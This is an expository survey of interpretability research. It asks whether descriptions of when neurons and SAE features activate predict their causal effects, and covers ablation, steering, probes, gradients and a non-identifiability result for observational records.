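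Residual streams seem to have a part like this. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that removing a layer's average direction from the stream opened gates that this direction normally keeps closed. Replacing it with a random direction of the same size had almost the same effect as removing it, so the gates weren't responding only to the stream's length. With another layer's average direction, which was nearly parallel to the original, the gates behaved almost normally.

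In OLMo-7B, neurons with a higher cosine between their input weights (w_in) and output weights (w_out) tend to have a positive gate less often. This trend holds across many neurons, but finding out how often a particular neuron's gate is positive requires running the model on text. Recording the strongest activations of all OLMo-7B's neurons took about 25 hours on one GPU, while computing the cosines took less than a minute.

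## Whether activation descriptions predict effects

If we could predict a component's effects from a description of when it activates, we could skip most of the work of tracing those effects. Researchers have tested such predictions by removing, swapping or amplifying the component's activation and checking whether the output changes as the description suggests. The accuracy of the predictions depends on how specific an effect the researchers look for.

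### Selective units in vision networks

The first tests used a measure of selectivity instead of written descriptions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit of several image classifiers with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

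In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units could be misleading, though they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

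Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, then measured the effect on each class separately. One of their networks classified photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy alone.

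Removing a more selective unit tended to do more harm to performance on the worst-affected class. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, the worst-affected classes also matched the images that activated the unit. A description such as "responds to beds" therefore predicted well which classes removing the unit would harm, but not how much the network's overall performance would fall.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing single units can mislead because other units may carry the same information. They instead trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective units to perform well, and selectivity sometimes made them perform worse. This doesn't contradict the result for the bed unit, because a network can rely on a selective unit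 that it could have learned to do without.

SAE features in language models show a similar pattern. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating features changed the output in the expected direction, but the most selective features were not the most influential, and each one contributed only a little.

### An audit of GPT-4's best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose the neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in Bills and colleagues' simulation test.

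Their first test stayed with activations. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on every string the description covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. This gave two measures:

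precision = share of covered strings that activate the neuron

recall = share of activating strings that the description covers

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. According to its description, one neuron responded to days of the week, but it activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence and not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

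The recall figure is a slightly harsh measure of the descriptions, because any activation above zero counted and GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples. These reasons don't explain the precision errors, because the neurons didn't activate at all on more than a third of the strings their descriptions covered.

Huang and colleagues explain how such a description can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to the years 2000 and 2001. The simulation test uses ten excerpts, the five that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so the test reveals the mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The description will therefore almost certainly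 get a perfect score, although one of the two years it names is wrong.

The second test used interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run into another, to check whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its description. Suppose we record a neuron's activation when the model runs on "The year after 2000 is", then insert it when the model runs on "The year after 2023 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

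Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions. One task, for example, was to name a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept, swapped the activations of the top 1 per cent, then the top 6 per cent and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

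On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Those chosen by descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that neurons were too small a unit for this test.

They also ranked neurons by a simple statistic, how strongly each neuron activated on the concept's tokens and how weakly on other tokens. Neurons chosen this way had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top fifth of them accounted for about 80 per cent of the causal effect. Part of this advantage is built in, because swapping an activation can change the answer only if the neuron's activation differs between the two runs. But the statistic is computed entirely from activations, so the activations contained information about effects that the written descriptions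 left out.

### Descriptions written from the output side

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of giving a language model the evidence for a description:

- MaxAct uses the texts that most strongly activate the component.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens that the component's writing vector raises most and the 50 it lowers most.
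- TokenChange fixes the component's activation at a high value on 32 random texts and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

VocabProj captures only the direct effect, while TokenChange also includes how later layers respond. Both take much less compute than searching a large body of text.

The researchers test each description in two ways. In the input-based evaluation, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the component more on average. In the output-based evaluation, the model under study continues short openings such as "I think" while the researchers hold the component's activation at raised values. They repeat this with two random components. A judge model then reads the description and the three sets of texts and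 picks the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Each cell gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input-based evaluation, then the output-based one:

| Evidence | Gemma-2-2B, residual SAE | Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAE | Llama-3.1-8B, residual SAE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
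| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, one description | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

A description that predicts a component's activations well may not predict its effects. For MLP features and neurons, descriptions based on activations were barely better than guessing at picking out the component's effect. Descriptions from Choi and colleagues at Transluce, which had outscored those of a human expert, passed the input-based evaluation 89.8 per cent of the time but the output-based one only 39 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several activation-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on interventions.

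MaxAct's descriptions did better on residual-stream features, picking the right texts 49 per cent of the time in Gemma and 72 per cent in Llama. In Llama they did as well as TokenChange and better than VocabProj, the two output-based methods. The output-based methods also did poorly on MLP components, never scoring above 46 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make any single component's effect hard to recognise.

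The input scores are not comparable between columns. An SAE feature's activation is usually exactly zero, and a description fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless description would pass about half the time.

Combining the three kinds of evidence raised both of Gemma's scores by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. The gains were smaller or absent for Llama's neurons, where VocabProj alone did best on outputs. Giving all the evidence to one explainer usually worked better for inputs, while joining three finished descriptions worked better for outputs.

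One feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Describing only its activations or only its effects would be misleading, but the two together suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post by the same researchers, describes another feature that activates on words such as "election" and "inauguration" and promotes "day", "week" and "year", as in "election year".

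Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two were similar for 41 per cent of features. For 23 per cent, they described different but complementary aspects, and for another 23 per cent, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

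Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found more differences with DAFI, an agent that describes a feature's inputs, its outputs and the link between them. They examined 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which both descriptions had passed their tests:

| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but linked | 63.7% | Tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai" |
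| No established link | 7.0% | "Progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

The line between the first two rows is a matter of judgement. For example, a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counted as a shift in meaning, though many people would call both sides legal language. The 70.7 per cent of features with non-equivalent sides therefore overstates how often an activation description would mislead someone about the general topic of the effect, though the description would still often fail to predict the words. A language model can also find a connection between many pairs of concepts, so we would need to know how often it links randomly paired descriptions before concluding much from the small share of features with no link.

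Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used effects to predict activations. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29 per cent of features appear "dead", meaning they never activated on the text researchers searched. For each of 1,850 such features, the team built 1,600 prompts from that feature's VocabProj and TokenChange results. At least one of these prompts activated the feature in 62 per cent of residual-stream cases and 9 per cent of MLP cases. In 73 per cent of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Such prompts are unlike typical text, so the result shows that the features can activate, but not that they matter in ordinary use.

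### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed that many SAE features are mainly either input features, which capture a pattern in the text so far, or output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To tell these apart, they calculated two scores for each feature from the 20 tokens that its writing vector raises most.

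The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on the list. For the output score, they gave the model the opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature, adding ten times the activation of the most active feature at that position. If r is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

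P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

In practice the output score depends mostly on the probability. A token ranked 1,000th out of 256,000 still gets a weight of 0.996, but its probability can't be more than 0.001. A high score therefore means that steering made one of the listed tokens very likely.

Two Gemma-2-2B features illustrate the difference. The tokens at the top of both lists are easy to interpret:

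| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | No clear effect | A sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

Strong steering with the first feature made the model continue as though the previous word had been "primary", as one might expect if the feature carries information about that word to later layers. Arad and colleagues count this feature as a failure for steering, but its activation description predicts the effect better than its token list does. The few features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly. Amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model keep writing "lenses", and amplifying a feature for "have" produced "been". Someone predicting effects from an activation description should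 therefore consider what usually follows the words that activate the feature, as well as the words themselves.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In roughly the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. This resembles the U-shape Liu and Deng found for coherent token lists in Gemma. Both scores depend on token lists, so features in the middle layers may have effects that the scores don't capture.

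To test whether the output score helps to choose features for steering, they counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random did not raise the average. Choosing features from late layers without using the score raised it to about 0.8, so the score helped beyond selecting for depth. But the test counts the same tokens that define the score, so some improvement was to be expected.

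AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test. It pairs SAE features with concepts, and a language model grades whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. These are the combined grades for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
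| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in steering with their filtered features over AxBench's original result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, however, the gain was 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Filtering also drops concepts whose features don't steer well, so the higher average doesn't mean steering improved for every concept.

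*From Input to Output* takes this into account by comparing grades as the share of retained features changes. On 500 AxBench pairs from Gemma-2-2B, selecting features by DAFI's descriptions scored 23.2 per cent higher than no filtering and 30.5 per cent higher than selecting them by the output score. The output score therefore did about 6 per cent worse than no filtering. The models and layers differ from those in Arad and colleagues' test, but the score is evidently not a reliable filter in every setting.

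### Predicting which features steer well

Researchers often start with activation statistics when choosing features for steering. They typically compare each feature's activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour, then select the features that differ most. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four versions of this approach. With Llama-2-7B, selecting features by the difference in average activation raised the success rate from 62.8 to 80.8 per cent on reducing toxic text and from 38.2 to 59.7 per cent on changing sentiment. Activations can evidently predict effects well when the comparison targets the behaviour of interest and researchers steer with many features at once.

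The exact ranking was less reliable. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from the features ranked 51st to 150th. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. If the features in that range are about equally useful, a few of the 32 sets should beat the original by luck, so this is weak evidence that a much better set exists. They also tried adding features whose writing vectors were similar to those of the top features. This usually helped a little, and on toxicity in Llama it raised the best method's success rate from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent.

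A feature's similarity to other features may also predict how strongly we have to steer with it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest multiple of a feature's writing vector that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this multiple with the vector's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours among the SAE's writing vectors. If two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also adds 2 units along the other. A feature with close neighbours should therefore need a smaller multiple, provided the neighbours also promote refusal.

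In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between a feature's crowding and the push needed to steer it was −0.546. It was −0.288 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and close to zero in one of that model's last layers. It was around −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B crowding predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, which found only 57.5 per cent of them, so the true relationship may be stronger. But if their explanation is right, crowded features are easier to steer partly because steering them also moves their neighbours. Needing only a small push would then be poor evidence of what a feature does by itself.

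### Objections to the output tests

Steering often raises activations far above anything the model normally produces, so a mismatch between a description and a steered text might be weak evidence about ordinary use. High strengths can also make the text incoherent, which forced Khan and colleagues to discard about 24 per cent of their results from one layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly controlled for this by choosing steering strengths that changed the model's predictions by a fixed amount. They also compared each feature with random ones amplified in the same way, so incoherence alone would not have helped the judge.

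DAFI's interventions are closer to normal conditions because the agent amplifies a feature in texts where it is already active, by default at the token that activates it most. The inputs and outputs still differed for most features, so amplifying features in unsuitable contexts can't fully explain the mismatch. But these interventions still raise the activation above its usual value, and the same change can have different effects in other contexts.

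The main problem with using a model as the judge is that the choice is easy. Suppose a feature promotes words for dogs, and the two random features promote legal terms and numbers. The description "animals" would let the judge pick the right texts, although it is far too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adopts the same three-way choice. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) instead has a model compare the description with text generated while the feature is amplified and while it is ablated.

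DAFI's output score penalises overly broad descriptions more directly. It adds up the logit increases of the tokens the description covers, subtracts the decreases of any tokens it wrongly covers, and divides by the total increase. If the description "animals" covers 8 of 10 units of increase but also 5 units of decrease, it scores 0.3. A second judge model agreed with the first on 87.1 per cent of pass decisions for output descriptions, so the results don't depend heavily on one judge. But DAFI revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds using these scores, which gives it an advantage over methods that write each description once.

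Token lists are also biased toward late layers, as they are in direct logit attribution. VocabProj's descriptions matched effects less well in early layers than in later ones, and Arad and colleagues' output score is based only on tokens from the same kind of list. TokenChange is less biased against early features, but it could still miss the effect of, for example, a feature that tracks position in a sentence.

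## Why observation alone does not fix a role

Better descriptions and fairer scoring would improve the results of these tests, but even a perfect record of a component's behaviour on ordinary text can leave its effects open. We saw earlier that activations alone don't reveal whether a neuron raises or lowers a logit. Recording the model's outputs as well would have settled that case. But there are cases that complete records of both activations and outputs don't settle:

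1. Natural inputs show a network's output only for the combinations of internal values that those inputs produce.
2. An intervention can create a combination that no natural input produces.
3. Two networks can agree on every combination that occurs naturally and disagree on others.
4. Therefore, the same records can fit many different effects of an intervention.

The first premise is true by definition. The second depends on the intervention, and the third on which networks we consider possible.

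### Two values that are always equal

Suppose that the last step of a network receives two internal values, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every natural input. Network P outputs x₁ and network Q outputs x₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One natural input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Another natural input | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The second input with x₁ raised by 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

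Suppose network P outputs x₁, network Q outputs x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ on every natural input. We can't tell P from Q however many natural inputs we record, yet raising x₁ alone by 1 raises P's output by 1 and leaves Q's unchanged. The same records also fit any network that outputs t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂, where t can be any number. Raising x₁ by 1 changes that network's output by t. If t is −3, the output falls by 3, so the records don't determine even the sign of the effect.

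The same thing could happen in a transformer. Suppose two copies of a language model differ only in what neurons A and B write. The two neurons are in the same layer and have identical reading vectors. In the first copy, A writes the vector w and B writes nothing, and in the second their roles are swapped. Both copies produce the same activations and output on every text, but removing A affects only the first copy. Exact duplicates are probably rare, but SAEs often split one concept among several features whose activations rise and fall together.

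### The general result

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether the activation statistics that people use to choose SAE features for steering or ablation determine what the intervention will do. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes to H. They define the intervention's first-order effect as

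α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output and E is the average over prompts.

Now let V contain every direction that we can build by scaling and adding the differences between natural activation vectors. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and a natural activation vector h₀, and define a second network by

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − h₀)

On natural prompts, x − h₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two networks give the same output. But the first-order effect in the second network is α + ū · ζ, where ū is the average of Δ(H). By Proposition 1, if ū has any component outside V, the records are compatible with every real value of α. The effect of the full intervention shifts by the same amount, so this ambiguity is not just an artifact of the first-order approximation.

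In the small example, V is the direction (1, 1) and ū is (1, 0). If we start from Q and choose ζ = (t, −t), we get the network whose output changes by t.

The proposition applies to anything calculated from the records, including correlations, rank tests, differences in average activation and probe weights. It assumes some smoothness, and that adding a linear function to a possible network always gives another possible network.

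Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents this as a deeper problem for interpretability than false findings from noisy data. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. A correction removes that kind of error, but it doesn't help to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

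### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

The probes that Guo and colleagues studied are linear regressions that predict the model's output from its activations. If the output rises by 2 for each unit of a feature's score, and an intervention raises the score by 3, the probe implies a change of 6. Calling this implied change ρ, they proved that

ρ − α = S + O − C

S, the Stein residual, arises when the regression's slope across prompts differs from the average of the model's slopes at individual prompts. O, the omitted-variable term, arises when the intervention changes different values from those that vary with the score across prompts. C, the edit-gradient covariance, arises when the size of the intervention's change is correlated across prompts with the model's sensitivity to that change. C is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

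They give a small example of each:

| Natural values | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | S = −2 |
| x₁ = x₂ | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | O = 1 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | C = −0.5 |

In the first row, the cubes of −1 and 1 are −1 and 1, so the regression finds a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. The second row is network Q. In the third row, the slope is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2, so the network is more sensitive when there is more to remove.

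The third row also shows that a first-order effect can differ from the actual effect. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 when x is 2 and changes nothing when x is already 0, so the average change is −0.5. The probe predicts this correctly, while the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. We therefore can't tell from the algebra which will be more accurate on real interventions.

### Tests on four models

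Guo and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They ablated one feature at a time and checked whether each method had predicted the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The errors below are in standard deviations of that log-probability:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
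|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes seem to do worse than chance because a prediction of zero counts as the wrong sign. They read only the last token position, so they predict no change for any feature that is inactive there, even if ablating it at other positions has an effect. Probes that read an average over all positions rarely had this problem, but their predictions were still too large. The first-order effect was typically between 6 and 30 per cent of the change they predicted.

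The gradient's predictions were almost exact for small amounts of steering, as expected, but less accurate for larger amounts. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for 4 to 24 per cent of one set of features. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65 and 74 per cent.

One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent. They ranked 39 features for this task with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates a feature's importance from recorded activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 35.3 per cent. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted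 both results closely.

This example was chosen afterwards, using a rule that required gradients to have picked more influential features than FDFI, so it can't show which method is better in general. A fairer test used each method to choose up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. Features chosen using gradients had larger effects than those chosen using correlations, rank tests or probe weights in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than features chosen using FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B. Recorded activations can therefore be a good way to find influential features, but they can't guarantee what an intervention will do.

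### Information that a model doesn't use

Long before this theorem, researchers knew that a probe can find information that the model ignores. Their probes usually predicted a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, rather than the model's output. In a simple example from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, networks learned to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, where it could not help with the task, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

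Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses what probes can find in its final vectors. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from what was left. Before any removal, it was right about 94 per cent of the time:

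| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

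A probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information from BERT did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as damaging. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property.

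These results concern only the final prediction step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues point out that the method also assumes that one can remove a property without removing anything else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern and proposed more precise ways to remove the information.

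The probe for true and false statements that Tiwari and colleagues studied shows the same separation between SAE features. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for features that also ranked high for the model. But removing the probe-only features changed fewer of the model's answers than removing the shared ones. This difference in answers was smaller when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent of answers, and removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent.

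Because of the omitted-variable term, a probe that predicts the output may give a large weight to a direction the model does not use, if that direction is correlated with one the model does use. Changing the unused direction would not affect the output.

This distinction is easy to lose in ordinary language, since "the layer encodes refusal" can sound like a statement about what the model does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers in a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the methods had established.

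### Whether richer data would help

A set of n prompts gives at most n − 1 independent differences between activation vectors. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven in a group, so V had at most ten dimensions. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions at each token position, so it is unsurprising that about 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering change lay outside V. This shows that the proposition applied to their samples, but activations from all natural text might vary in many more directions.

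With enough varied text, V might include every direction, and the proposition would no longer apply. We still might not know the effects of small changes. The values −1 and 1 span the number line, but the outputs x³ and x are equal at both values. To estimate a slope from records alone, we would need inputs whose activations are close together and differ in the direction that interests us.

Researchers can also write inputs that separate things that usually occur together. If most of the cheerful texts in a dataset are about holidays, they can add cheerful texts about tax. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same, which only a magnet can do. But no text can separate neurons A and B, because their reading vectors make their activations equal. We could distinguish their effects only by changing one of them directly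 or by looking at their weights.

### Whether fewer possible networks would help

The proof works only if the second network, F_ζ, is possible, so knowing enough about the network may let us avoid the proof's conclusion. If we knew that the output depended only on x₁, P would be the only possibility consistent with the records. Weaker knowledge can still narrow the range. For example, if we knew that the output was a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and that raising either by 1 could change it by at most 1, then t would have to be between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ could then not lower the output, but might leave it unchanged.

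Assuming that the network is smooth helps less than one might expect. A limit on how quickly the gradient changes doesn't help, because adding a linear function shifts the gradient by the same amount everywhere and so doesn't affect how quickly it changes.

Knowing that the network is a transformer doesn't help with A and B either, since both copies are transformers, but knowing how it was trained might help. If training penalised the squared size of the weights, the penalty would be smallest when A and B each wrote half of w, so we might expect removing A to have half the effect. That guess would be reasonable, but it would come from our knowledge of training, not from the records. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations when many fit the same observations, and using richer interventions when several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour.

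### Gradients and weights as evidence

The theorem applies to someone who has only records of activations and outputs. Interpretability researchers usually have the weights as well, so they know the function F. They can tell the two copies apart by looking at the writing vectors of A and B. For components whose effects pass through many layers, they can calculate the gradient. Guo and colleagues say that for a fixed model with available weights, gradients determine the first-order effect on the observed prompts.

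Whether a gradient counts as an observation depends on whether we look at how researchers calculate it or at what it means. The backward pass doesn't change any activation. It combines the weights with activations from an ordinary run. But the result is, by definition,

∂F/∂x₁ = limit of [F(x₁ + ε, x₂) − F(x₁, x₂)] / ε as ε approaches 0

which is the effect of raising x₁ slightly while holding x₂ fixed. For network P it is 1, and for Q it is 0, although their records are identical. The extra information comes from the weights.

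A gradient is therefore best understood as a calculation of what a very small intervention would do. Joshi and colleagues separate questions about what varies together from questions about what would happen if we changed something, and argue that we can't answer the second kind with evidence for the first. We can use a gradient to answer the second kind for a small change without making it. So if we have the weights, we can learn part of a component's functional role without altering anything inside the model.

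This knowledge is local. Joshi and colleagues warn that a model's sensitivity on some inputs may not carry over to others, and the steering results show that gradients also become unreliable for large changes, even on the same inputs. The weights still determine the effect of a large change, but in a deep network the general way to calculate that effect is to make the change and run the model, which is an intervention.

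Even if we knew the effects exactly, we couldn't tell which direction the model uses to represent something. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many steering directions at one layer can have equivalent effects on a model's behaviour, because moving the activations along many directions doesn't change the output at all. Network Q has the same property. Adding 1 to x₂ raises its output by 1, and so does adding 1 to x₂ and 5 to x₁. Both changes work equally well for steering, although natural inputs always change x₁ and x₂ by the same amount.

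## What interventions add and where they mislead

Interventions can answer questions that recordings of ordinary runs leave open, such as how a large change to a component would affect the model. But each result shows the effect of one particular change, and that effect can be a poor guide to what the component normally does.

### What each method can show

An ablation has to put something in place of the component's activation. Suppose that a neuron raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 for each unit of its activation, which is 10 on the current text:

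| Ablation | Replacement activation | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | 9, the average over many texts | −0.5 |
| Resample | 6, the value on an unrelated text | −2 |

These results differ because most of the neuron's activation is present in almost any text. Later layers may rely on that steady part as if it were a constant, and zero ablation removes it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call zero an arbitrary value for this reason, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

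The information that mean ablation removes depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, and the model needs that fact for the task, but an average over these sentences would preserve it. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserved the grammatical information at each position.

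Activation patching is another name for the interchange intervention described earlier, in which replacing an activation should change the answer in a specific way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of copying one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to switch the answer. Other components may carry the same information, so the result doesn't show that the model needs this one.

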